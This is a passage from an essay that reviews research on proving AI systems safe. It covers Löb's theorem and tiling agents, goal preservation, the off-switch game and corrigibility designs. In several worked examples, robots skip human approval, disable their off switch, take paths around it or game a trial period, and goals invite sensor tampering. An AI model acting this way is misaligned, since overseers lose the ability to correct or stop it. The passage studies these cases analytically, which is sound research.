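These proofs assume that programs can run forever. With a time limit, a checker can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs if it is always right. Otherwise a program could run the checker on its own code, get the verdict early, and use the remaining time to do the opposite. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could check all their states. In practice there are too many to check, since even 266 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

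Nayebi's Proposition 5 describes a safety check that is fast but not certain. The checker simulates the agent in its environment for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and repeats this many times with fresh random choices to estimate how often a violation occurs. It adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and the noise averages out over many runs. If the estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter, the checker reports "SAFE". The running time is polynomial in the length of the descriptions, which makes the check practical for horizons of a few thousand words.

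To run this check, someone must supply four things:

- the agent's code
- a description of the environment that is complete enough to simulate, including any people in it
- the horizon
- a test that recognises a violation when one occurs

The description of the environment is the hardest to supply. If the simulated people react differently from real ones, the result holds only for the simulation. In the earlier notation for guarantees, M has a single member, which is already specified. So the check deals with undecidability only by assuming that the environment is known.

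The check also allows more risk than the proposition's definition of a safe pair, which requires no chance of a violation within the horizon. An agent with a 10% chance of catastrophe would nearly always pass, since 10% is below the threshold of a quarter. A stricter threshold requires more runs. The checker needs about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure when the risk is one in a million. And an agent that waits until just after the horizon to do harm will pass however many runs there are.

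### Are safe policies vanishingly rare?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes stronger claims, including that checking safety is intractable even for finite systems and that safe policies are so rare that training will never find one.

Yao's result about checking starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding that. The proof is sound, but it covers only tolerances below 1/2ᵐ, and Yao applies it to systems that may fail at most once in a billion operations. One in a billion is below 1/2ᵐ only if m is 29 or less, which leaves at most about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests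 without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, assuming that the tests resemble actual use and that no opponent chooses the inputs.

Yao claims that the safe settings of a common type of neural network have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible settings. The proof shows that a small change to a safe network can reduce its safety margin. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the settings, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe under every sufficiently small change. Such a network is surrounded by a ball of safe networks, which has volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, although random sampling should find none if the safe policies take up no volume.

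The claim about training relies on axioms, one of which is that the safe set is "thin", with at least one dimension fewer than a surface that divides the space in two. In three dimensions, a line is thin. Yao justifies this axiom by saying that many simultaneous safety constraints confine the safe policies to a set of very low dimension. That holds if the constraints are equations, but many safety rules are limits, which don't reduce the dimension. Requiring a dose to be exactly 5 units removes a dimension, while requiring it to be at most 5 units removes none. Another axiom is that a training path will miss any thin set. A random curve would, but training is directed towards a target, much as a marble in a bowl settles towards the lowest point, even though a point is thinner than a line.

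Yao also argues that what holds for perfect safety holds when a small error is acceptable. The proof assumes that every policy that meets a loose tolerance also meets a stricter one, when the reverse is true. The final argument is based on counting functions. There are 65,536 functions that assign a yes or no to each combination of four bits, and Yao supposes that only one of them is safe. Even if that were true, it would not show that a safe function is hard to build, because correct addition is just as rare among all possible functions and is easy to program.

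### Designing a program together with its proof

Rice's theorem applies to "adds two numbers correctly" as much as to "never causes harm". People can still build calculators because a designer only has to write one program that she understands, not sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't. Undecidability is a problem for an examiner who must give the right verdict on every submitted program, but a designer can throw away any program she can't prove correct and write a simpler one. Engineers have built compilers and operating-system kernels with proofs this way. The cap on the painkiller pump is a small example, since its one-line proof is valid even if nobody can predict what dose the rest of the program will propose.

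This seems to me-

at least for programs that people write by hand-a complete reply to the argument from undecidability. It is weaker for neural networks, because developers produce them by training and do not write them line by line with a proof in mind.

Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper that admits only programs with a checkable certificate. It never has to admit an unsafe program, but it will reject some safe ones, because any sound rulebook of n bits omits a compliant program of about n bits. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. But random programs have little in common with AI agents, so the simulations are weak evidence of how often an agent would be a hard case.

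Some papers draw conclusions about every powerful AI from theorems about all programs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the halting problem that sufficiently powerful AI models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". But a computer that can run any program may be running a calculator, whose behaviour is predictable. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain ways of self-modifying, no procedure can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve safety, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. That doesn't follow, because a system can keep changing what it computes while a fixed part enforces a safety limit. For example, a pump controller might rewrite its dosing method every night but be unable to alter its last line, which caps the dose. A one-line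 proof that the dose never exceeds the cap would cover every version.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and propose instead to build systems from proven parts and guarantee that they halt. A "judge function" checks each input and output. If it rejects an output, the system substitutes a default that the judge accepts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes and the judge always has an output to check. The system therefore never emits an output that the judge rejects, however opaque the network is.

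The guarantee can fail when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a finite system can still be intractable, and that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite systems. Exhaustive checking can indeed be intractable, since a network that reads 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. But the filter doesn't require checking them all, and a designer needs a guarantee for only one system.

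A more serious difficulty is that a program can halt and still be unsafe. An insulin controller that stops after a set number of steps leaves its patient without insulin, and a program that halts after one action can do harm with that action. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it. A proof does not require halting either, since a pump controller that loops forever never exceeds its cap if it applies the cap on every pass.

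They also assume that someone has already written the judge function, and call defining it the main practical difficulty. The judge checks inputs and outputs, so it provides an output guarantee. This guarantee prevents harm only if the outputs the judge accepts are safe, just as the cap on the painkiller pump protects a patient only if the doses it allows are safe for that patient.

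## Proofs that an agent keeps its goal

A judge function checks an agent's outputs, regardless of the reasoning behind them. Other researchers have tried to prove that an agent's reasoning will lead it to pursue a given goal, and to keep pursuing it after rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky asked for this kind of theorem in 2010, when a detailed design along these lines already existed.

### The Gödel machine

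*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the environment. Alongside it runs a proof searcher, which generates new programs paired with proofs. The searcher tries to prove a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new program now has a higher expected utility than keeping the old one. When it succeeds, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

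Schmidhuber argues that such a machine won't miss a larger improvement by accepting the first small one it finds. If it keeps its old program, it continues to search, so the utility of keeping that program already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. The goal also tends to survive, because every rewrite has to be an improvement according to the utility function in force at the time, and a program with a different goal would normally do worse by that standard.

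The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the costs and rewards, the environment, the initial software and the utility function, together with ordinary mathematics and probability theory. One hardware axiom describes how a 64-bit pointer moves to the next instruction at each step. The environment axioms specify a set M of possible environments, which may contain every computable environment or only a single, entirely predictable one. So even in this design, which researchers often cite as the model of a self-verifying AI, the proofs depend on more than internal properties. Schmidhuber rightly remarks that anyone can formalise such assumptions, but they may still be false.

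His optimality theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent, which isn't quite enough, because consistent axioms can be false. In one of his examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and a short proof shows that the machine should break off a slow set-up phase and start pressing. Suppose the axioms describe the lever wrongly, and it stops giving rewards after a week. By then, the machine may have replaced its general problem solver with a loop that only presses the lever, even though every step of its proof was valid.

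A false axiom can also make the machine's proof system inconsistent. The machine can record what it observes as a theorem without proving it, so if an axiom rules out some input and that input arrives, the machine can derive a contradiction. It can then prove anything, including a target theorem for a disastrous rewrite. Axioms that give the input a small probability avoid this.

The machine must also pass up every improvement it cannot prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They prove that if an automatic gate always reaches a decision on a proposed update, it cannot accept all real improvements and nothing else. Their proof, which they also checked by computer, is modelled on Turing's proof about the halting problem. It uses an update that runs the gate on its own code and then makes the gate's verdict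 wrong.

A gate can decide correctly if "improvement" means a better score on a test of limited length. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the tested score rises with every update while the true score falls. If the test lasts 1,000 steps, for instance, each version could do slightly better during those steps and worse afterwards. This is a good reason to want proofs about the real goal, if someone can write axioms that describe it.

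### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the machine has found a proof. It may not find one for the rewrites that matter most, those that create a successor that makes its own proofs and decisions. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that "tile", meaning each approves the construction of a successor much like itself, with similar goals.

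In the simplest case, an agent reasons in a formal theory T and takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule but runs faster. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will act only on a proof in T. To approve the successor, it must then infer "this action achieves the goal" from "T proves that this action achieves the goal". T does not allow this inference in general, even though the agent itself acts on T's proofs, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

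□P means "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to □L → P, so L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P is true".

1. If T proves L, T also proves □L, because it can check the proof. From L and □L together, T proves P. T can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
2. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
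3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", a theory that proves □P → P also proves that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, so the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself by proving that the copy's proofs are reliable. It could check each of its successor's actions separately, but then there would be little point in building a faster or cleverer one.

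The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it arises in most of the standard logics of knowledge and belief, once they can express sentences like L, and proposes two logics that avoid it. Limiting a reasoner's memory and time does not remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for such reasoners too.

One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be the base theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and so on for a hundred generations. An agent that started with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ could make the million code changes that worried Yudkowsky, so the limit may matter less in practice than in principle. Still, it is odd for self-improvement to make every generation logically weaker than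 its parent. In another construction, all generations share one theory, which contains an unspecified number κ. Each agent accepts its successor's proofs about κ as true of κ − 1, so trust shrinks with each generation while the theory stays the same.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent knows only in part, and very crudely to probabilistic ones. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

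Trusting its successors can also stop an agent from achieving its goal. In the procrastination paradox, an agent's goal is to press a button at some time, either itself or through a successor. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no reason to press it today. If every successor reasons the same way, no agent ever presses the button, even though they all keep the goal.

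### Tiling with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this fact to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility.

Such agents can have other reasons to change themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows one of the usual decision theories refuses. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay. Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.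 This agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

Their theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is "fairness", which in its basic form means that utility depends only on how the agent effectively behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs something like this, since otherwise the environment could punish tiling. This would happen if, for example, someone gave money only to agents that had altered their own code.

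The theorem requires only that the agent believe the world is fair, whether or not it is, because the expectations in the theorem are calculated from the agent's prior. If the agent is wrong, it will still see no reason to change, and it will lose the eccentric's money. The theorem remains true in that case because it describes what the agent would choose, not whether the agent is right about the world.

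Demski and colleagues also have to exclude cases where an agent fails to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent chooses between red and green twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it picks red the other time is more than two-thirds, red has the higher expected payoff, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. One version of updateless decision theory can keep choosing red for this reason, and an agent using it would then have a reason to rewrite its decision rule.

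The most informative theorem assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's action in only one situation. It also requires the agent to estimate a choice's value as accurately before working out the choice as after, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Demski and colleagues also call the further results they hope for "woefully unrealistic". Twelve years after the Löbian obstacle was described, the theorems still cover only idealised agents and no system that anyone has built.

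### GOLEM

Goertzel expected goal preservation to be much easier to prove if a few parts of the system stayed fixed. A friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals, and he realised that his design already contained one. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* gives the design its later name, short for "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture". It has seven parts:

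- The **Operating Program** controls what the system does at present.
- The **Goal Evaluator**, the "Chinese parent", sits outside the rest of the system and scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal.
- The **Historical Repository** stores the system's past states and actions and what it has recorded about the environment.
- The **Predictor** estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to a given future.
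- The **Tester** rates candidate Predictors by how well they would have predicted the past.
- The **Searcher** looks for programs that score well on whatever measure it receives.
- The **Metaprogram** uses the Searcher to find better Operating Programs, Predictors and Searchers, and divides computing resources among these searches.

The Tester and the Metaprogram never change, but the Operating Program, the Predictor and the Searcher can improve without limit. The Metaprogram chooses a new Operating Program by calculating each candidate's expected score from the Predictor's probabilities and the Goal Evaluator's scores, and picking the highest-scoring one. The goal includes keeping this whole arrangement.

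Goertzel conjectured that such a system will keep its architecture while it seeks to maximise its goal, if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He got partway through a proof but did not publish one, and called the theorems he had sketched "pretty weak". The conjecture is plausible because so little in the design could drift. But it is only a claim that the system *seeks* to maximise its goal. Neither assumption requires the Predictor to be accurate, and the Tester can check a Predictor only against past data. If conditions change, a Predictor with a perfect record may lead GOLEM to choose an Operating Program that does great harm, even though every part of the system has followed its instructions.

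The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about the Goal Evaluator. Abram Demski asked whether a narrow AI, one without general abilities, could do the job. Goertzel first answered that it would have to be a giant simulation engine without goals of its own. A second AGI might improve that engine, but that AGI would need its own Goal Evaluator, a "Chinese grandparent", and the series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or hard-wired code. After the exchange, he changed the design so that the Searcher learns fast approximations to a slower base evaluator. He suspected that building a Goal Evaluator that revises a goal's details as the world changes, while keeping its spirit, would be harder than preserving a formally defined goal.

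Goertzel's later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), proposes higher-level goals about how a system's goals may change. It bases them on fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a process leaves some state unchanged. In a simple case, if each rewrite halves the distance between any two goals, repeated rewriting converges on a single goal. If the first rewrite moves the original goal by a distance d, the final goal lies at most 2d from the original. Such a bound is useful only if the measure of distance matches what people care about, since two goals can be similar in form and still lead to very different worlds.

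### From a kept goal to a good outcome

Suppose one of these efforts succeeded completely. Someone has proved that an agent always chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by its own beliefs, and that it will go on doing so through every rewrite. For anything to follow about outcomes, at least four more conditions must hold:

- The agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate enough.
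- Its actuators work, so that its commands have the physical effects it expects.
- Its hardware runs the code correctly, and nobody tampers with it.
- Its goal refers to the things its designers had in mind.

All four depend on something outside the code, and MIRI's research programme reflected this. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list realistic world-models and value specification as problems separate from "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about a smarter successor.

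The condition on beliefs has an exact form. Let U(p) be the true expected utility of policy p and V(p) the agent's estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than δ. If the agent chooses policy c, because V(c) is highest, and the best policy is really b, then

U(c) ≥ V(c) − δ ≥ V(b) − δ ≥ U(b) − 2δ.

The agent therefore loses at most 2δ compared with the best policy. This bound links a theorem about the agent's internals to an outcome, but δ depends on how well the agent's beliefs match the world, so nobody can determine it from the code alone. Maximising makes the problem worse, because the agent is more likely to choose a policy whose value it overestimates.

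A medical example shows the effect a large δ can have. An agent whose goal is to keep patients alive must choose between two drugs. Drug A saves 99% of patients without a certain allergy but only 50% of those with it. Drug B saves 90% of both groups. The agent's prior puts the allergy rate at one in 1,000, but the rate among the patients it treats is one in five. A test is positive for 90% of allergic patients and 10% of the others.

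When a patient tests positive, the agent applies Bayes' rule and concludes that the chance of an allergy is about 0.9%. It therefore expects drug A to save 98.6% of such patients, and prescribes it. The true chance of an allergy after a positive test is 69%, so drug A saves only 65%. Out of 1,000 patients who test positive, about 350 die, whereas 100 would have died if the agent had chosen drug B.

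This agent has the right goal, reasons without error and gives the drug it intends to give. Its prior is an allergy rate that might have come from a different hospital, which is far less strange than Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Because it treats that rate as known, it doesn't correct it as patients die, as an agent that was unsure of the rate would. Proving that the agent keeps its goal doesn't help these patients. If it builds a faster version of itself with the same goal and prior, and that version treats ten times as many people, about ten times as many will die.

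Actuators fail in simpler ways. A pump controller may request the right dose while a blocked tube stops it from reaching the patient. The hardware condition is harder to state, because proofs about code usually treat the agent as separate from the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that a real agent is part of its environment and has to reason about itself that way. *Understanding Trust* mentions a robot that modifies itself with a soldering iron, but the paper's theorems assume that every self-modification works, so they don't cover the agent that results if the iron slips.

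Meeting all four conditions still does not guarantee a good outcome, because there may be no good action. In Goertzel's example, aliens destroy any planet that has a sufficiently intelligent AI, even if the AI knows all about them.

### What the goal refers to

One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. This goal is definite enough to prove things about, but it concerns only the two bits, and the designers presumably care about whatever normally switches them on. If the machine can set the bits by tampering with a sensor, its goal gives it no reason not to.

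de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers goals about the world itself. These depend on the agent's *ontology*, its model of what the world contains. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it replaces its model with a quantum one, that model may not mention atoms at all. The goal is then undefined, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A goal about sensory inputs avoids the crisis, because the inputs remain the same when the model changes, but he finds this unsatisfactory, since inputs are only a proxy for what designers care about.

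He proposes matching the old and new models by their structure. He looks for translations in both directions that make the models' predictions about movements and observations agree as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matches each old end to the corresponding new end and divides the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal becomes standing at the new right-hand end, as most people would expect.

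With the same numbers, the translation gives a less clear answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the translation would assign a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. That may be reasonable, but it depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to be next to the end or just past the middle, and the translation uses no information about that. An agent could therefore preserve its original formula and still have to guess what it was for. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

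Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values raise this difficulty even before an AI changes its model, because people care about *latent variables*, things in their picture of the world that they do not observe directly. In his example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world includes a genocide in a distant country. The person would strongly prefer the world without it, but will probably miss it in the pictures and rank the two worlds about the same.

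More pictures would help only if the AI already knew which differences mattered. Some variables people care about may also have no counterpart in a better model of the world. A doctor who believed in the four humours might have asked a machine to keep a patient's humours in balance. A machine with modern medical knowledge would find nothing in the body that fits the request, but it could do a great deal for the patient's health, which is surely what the doctor wanted. A proof that the machine will always pursue "balanced humours" would not help it pursue health instead, and might prevent it from doing so.

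### Unknown physics

If the designers knew the laws of physics completely, they could in principle state all four conditions in physical terms and try to prove them. A checked proof would still hold after a trillion steps. Without that knowledge, some undiscovered effect might corrupt the memory that holds the agent's goal, or give a harmless-looking action terrible consequences. The code alone can't rule this out, because its effects depend on the laws of physics.

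Defenders of the proof programme reply that uncertainty about physics is like any other uncertainty, and that an agent can still make the best decision given what it knows. This is a good answer to the claim that unknown physics makes rational action impossible, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the best decision given what an agent knows may still turn out badly. Even if the agent spreads its belief over many possible laws, its prior may leave out the true ones.

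Yudkowsky's argument that checked proofs do not accumulate risk concerns logical errors. If a physical effect has a small, independent chance of corrupting each rewrite undetected, that risk does accumulate. Engineers can reduce it by running the proof checker on several machines and comparing the results. But if the hardware axioms are false in a way that affects every machine alike, all the copies will give the same wrong answer.

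## Proofs that an agent defers to people

In the example of the two drugs, a doctor who noticed the deaths could have stopped the agent if it had let her. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. Corrigibility is attractive in an unknown environment because an agent that people can stop doesn't have to be right about the world from the start. But an agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Several researchers have tried to prove that a suitably designed agent would not resist.

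### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

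A rational human allows the robot's action when its value to her, U, is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting for her decision yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone can expect at most the larger of E[U] and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

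Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to an action being worth +10 and 0.1 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. If she errs 20% of the time, the good actions she approves contribute 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and the bad ones she approves subtract 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2. Waiting is then worth 7, which is less than 8, so the robot acts without asking.

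The break-even error rate here is 10%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting gains by waiting only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to err by acting. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that ignoring the human is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions.

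All this assumes that the robot's figures are right. Suppose the action is really good only half the time. Acting is then worth 0, and waiting for the human who errs 20% of the time is worth 3. But the robot still puts that chance at 0.9, so it acts and skips a check that would have helped.

Designers could make the robot less sure of itself. A robot that put the odds of its action being good at 50:50 would wait for this human, but if the action is in fact good nine times in ten, waiting lowers the average payoff by 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, and it became steeper as the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing an imperfect human will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty, but the example with 0.9 and 0.1 shows that uncertainty alone does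 not guarantee this.

The theorem assumes that the human's decision depends in the right way on U. This is an assumption about the robot's environment, because the human is part of it. If something pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes, but mainly when little is at stake. That assumption is generous, since people also make mistakes about important things, especially in unfamiliar situations.

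Another limitation they point out is that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the robot could consult another source that errs 5% of the time. Disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding would be worth 8.5, more than either acting at once or waiting for the human, who errs 20% of the time.

### Russell's programme

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, has built a research programme on this idea. His *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposes three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. The mathematical version is a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff but only the human knows what determines it.

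In conference slides, Russell (2017) said he wanted a theorem showing that a human is better off with a robot than without it, assuming the robot solves a certain formal problem arbitrarily well. Researchers would then gradually make the formal problem more realistic. Unlike Yudkowsky's programme, which concerns only the robot's reasoning, this theorem would also draw a conclusion about people's welfare, so it needs premises about people.

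Russell claims only that, "at least in simple cases", there are designs that are provably beneficial under "certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he specifies that the result depends on the "support and bias" of the robot's prior over human rewards. The support is the set of possible rewards to which the prior gives weight, and depending on it is the realizability assumption again, applied to what people want. If the robot in the example gave no weight to the possibility of −10, it would expect to gain nothing from asking, and the slightest chance of human error would make it act without asking.

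The assumption that people's choices reveal their values also has problems. Russell notes that people lose chess games they are trying to win. He expects that robots will need much better models of human thinking before they can learn from irrational behaviour, and he adds that people's values conflict and that some people are evil. Even perfectly rational behaviour may reveal too little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action is best for two different goals, a robot that infers goals from such actions may never become sure of the true one. For example, a person fills the kettle whether they want tea or coffee, so a robot that sees only this step can't learn which drink to make, however often it watches.

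The programme's strength is that it puts the human into the mathematics, where others can examine the assumptions about her.

### Errors in what the agent takes for granted

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's reward function contains a bug. In the first example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot learns about θ from the human's recommendations. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

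The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ. The bug and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases, and the human loses 50 in each, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that contains θ, which is where the error is. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply, since it requires the robot's beliefs about the human's reward to be correct. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, and a designer who could rule out every error in the prior and the reward function would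 hardly need one.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, switch it off before it does harm. She gets a value of 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the environment contains a path around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it, and the expected value is negative again. The robot has the same code and the same bug in both games.

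If the reward for accepting shutdown is large, even a robot that works properly will try to get itself switched off instead of doing anything useful. Stuart Armstrong's proposal of "utility indifference" would instead give the robot exactly the reward it expected from continuing. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

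Milli and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and then acts independently only if its model has predicted the human's choices well. Carey describes a robot that classes a better action and a worse one as the same action. Whenever the human chooses the better one, the robot records a correct prediction. After a trial with no recorded errors, it acts independently and performs the worse action every time.

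Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if the rest is full of mistakes. This seems sensible, because a proof about the module doesn't depend on anyone having specified human values correctly. But such a proof is an output guarantee. The larger system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey's games show that this depends partly on what the environment offers it.

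### Nayebi's ranked utilities

The design in Nayebi's 2025 paper rewards deference directly, so the agent doesn't need to be uncertain to defer. The requirements come from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes the request, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi first shows that no single ordinary reward can secure all of this in every environment where the agent can rewire its own reward and some catastrophes score well. He therefore uses five separate utilities, in order of priority:

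1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task:** ordinary usefulness, which lies between −B and B.

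The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. For example, let B be 1, let the impact penalty be either 0 or −1, and let the weights be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the maximum impact and fails at the task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting is therefore always better. Similar comparisons show that the best policy is also truthful and has minimal impact.

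This theorem covers a single round and makes no assumptions about the human, who may be irrational or asleep. In the earlier example, Nayebi's agent would wait for the human who errs 20% of the time. Waiting gives up 1 if the agent's estimate of 0.9 is correct and gains 3 if the true figure is 0.5, which seems worthwhile for an agent in unfamiliar surroundings.

But waiting is something the agent does, and whether people benefit is a separate matter. Nayebi proves that neither implies the other. In one of his examples, the human approves everything, the action is worth −2 and shutdown would have been worth −1. The agent defers perfectly and does harm. To prove that the expected benefit is at least zero, he adds conditions from later work by Carey and Tom Everitt:

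- **Obedience:** if the human chooses "off", the agent really does go off.
- **Vigilance:** the human chooses "off" whenever, given what she has seen, the action is worth less than shutdown.
- **Caution:** immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero.

If the switch works and the human is vigilant, the result is on average at least as good as shutdown, and Caution makes shutdown at least harmless. The proof is short and correct, but each condition is partly about the world. Nayebi derives Obedience from the agent's waiting, but waiting is enough only if the switch works. The second utility discourages the agent from breaking the switch but doesn't penalize it for leaving an already broken switch alone.

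Vigilance requires the human to know enough about the world to tell whether the action is better than shutdown, because the comparison uses the true odds. If nobody understands the environment, even an attentive and well-meaning overseer can fail this condition. Caution fails wherever switching off is itself dangerous, as it would be for an aeroplane's only flight controller. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to specific circumstances, because the same response to a shutdown request may not be desirable in all of them.

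### What the error bounds require

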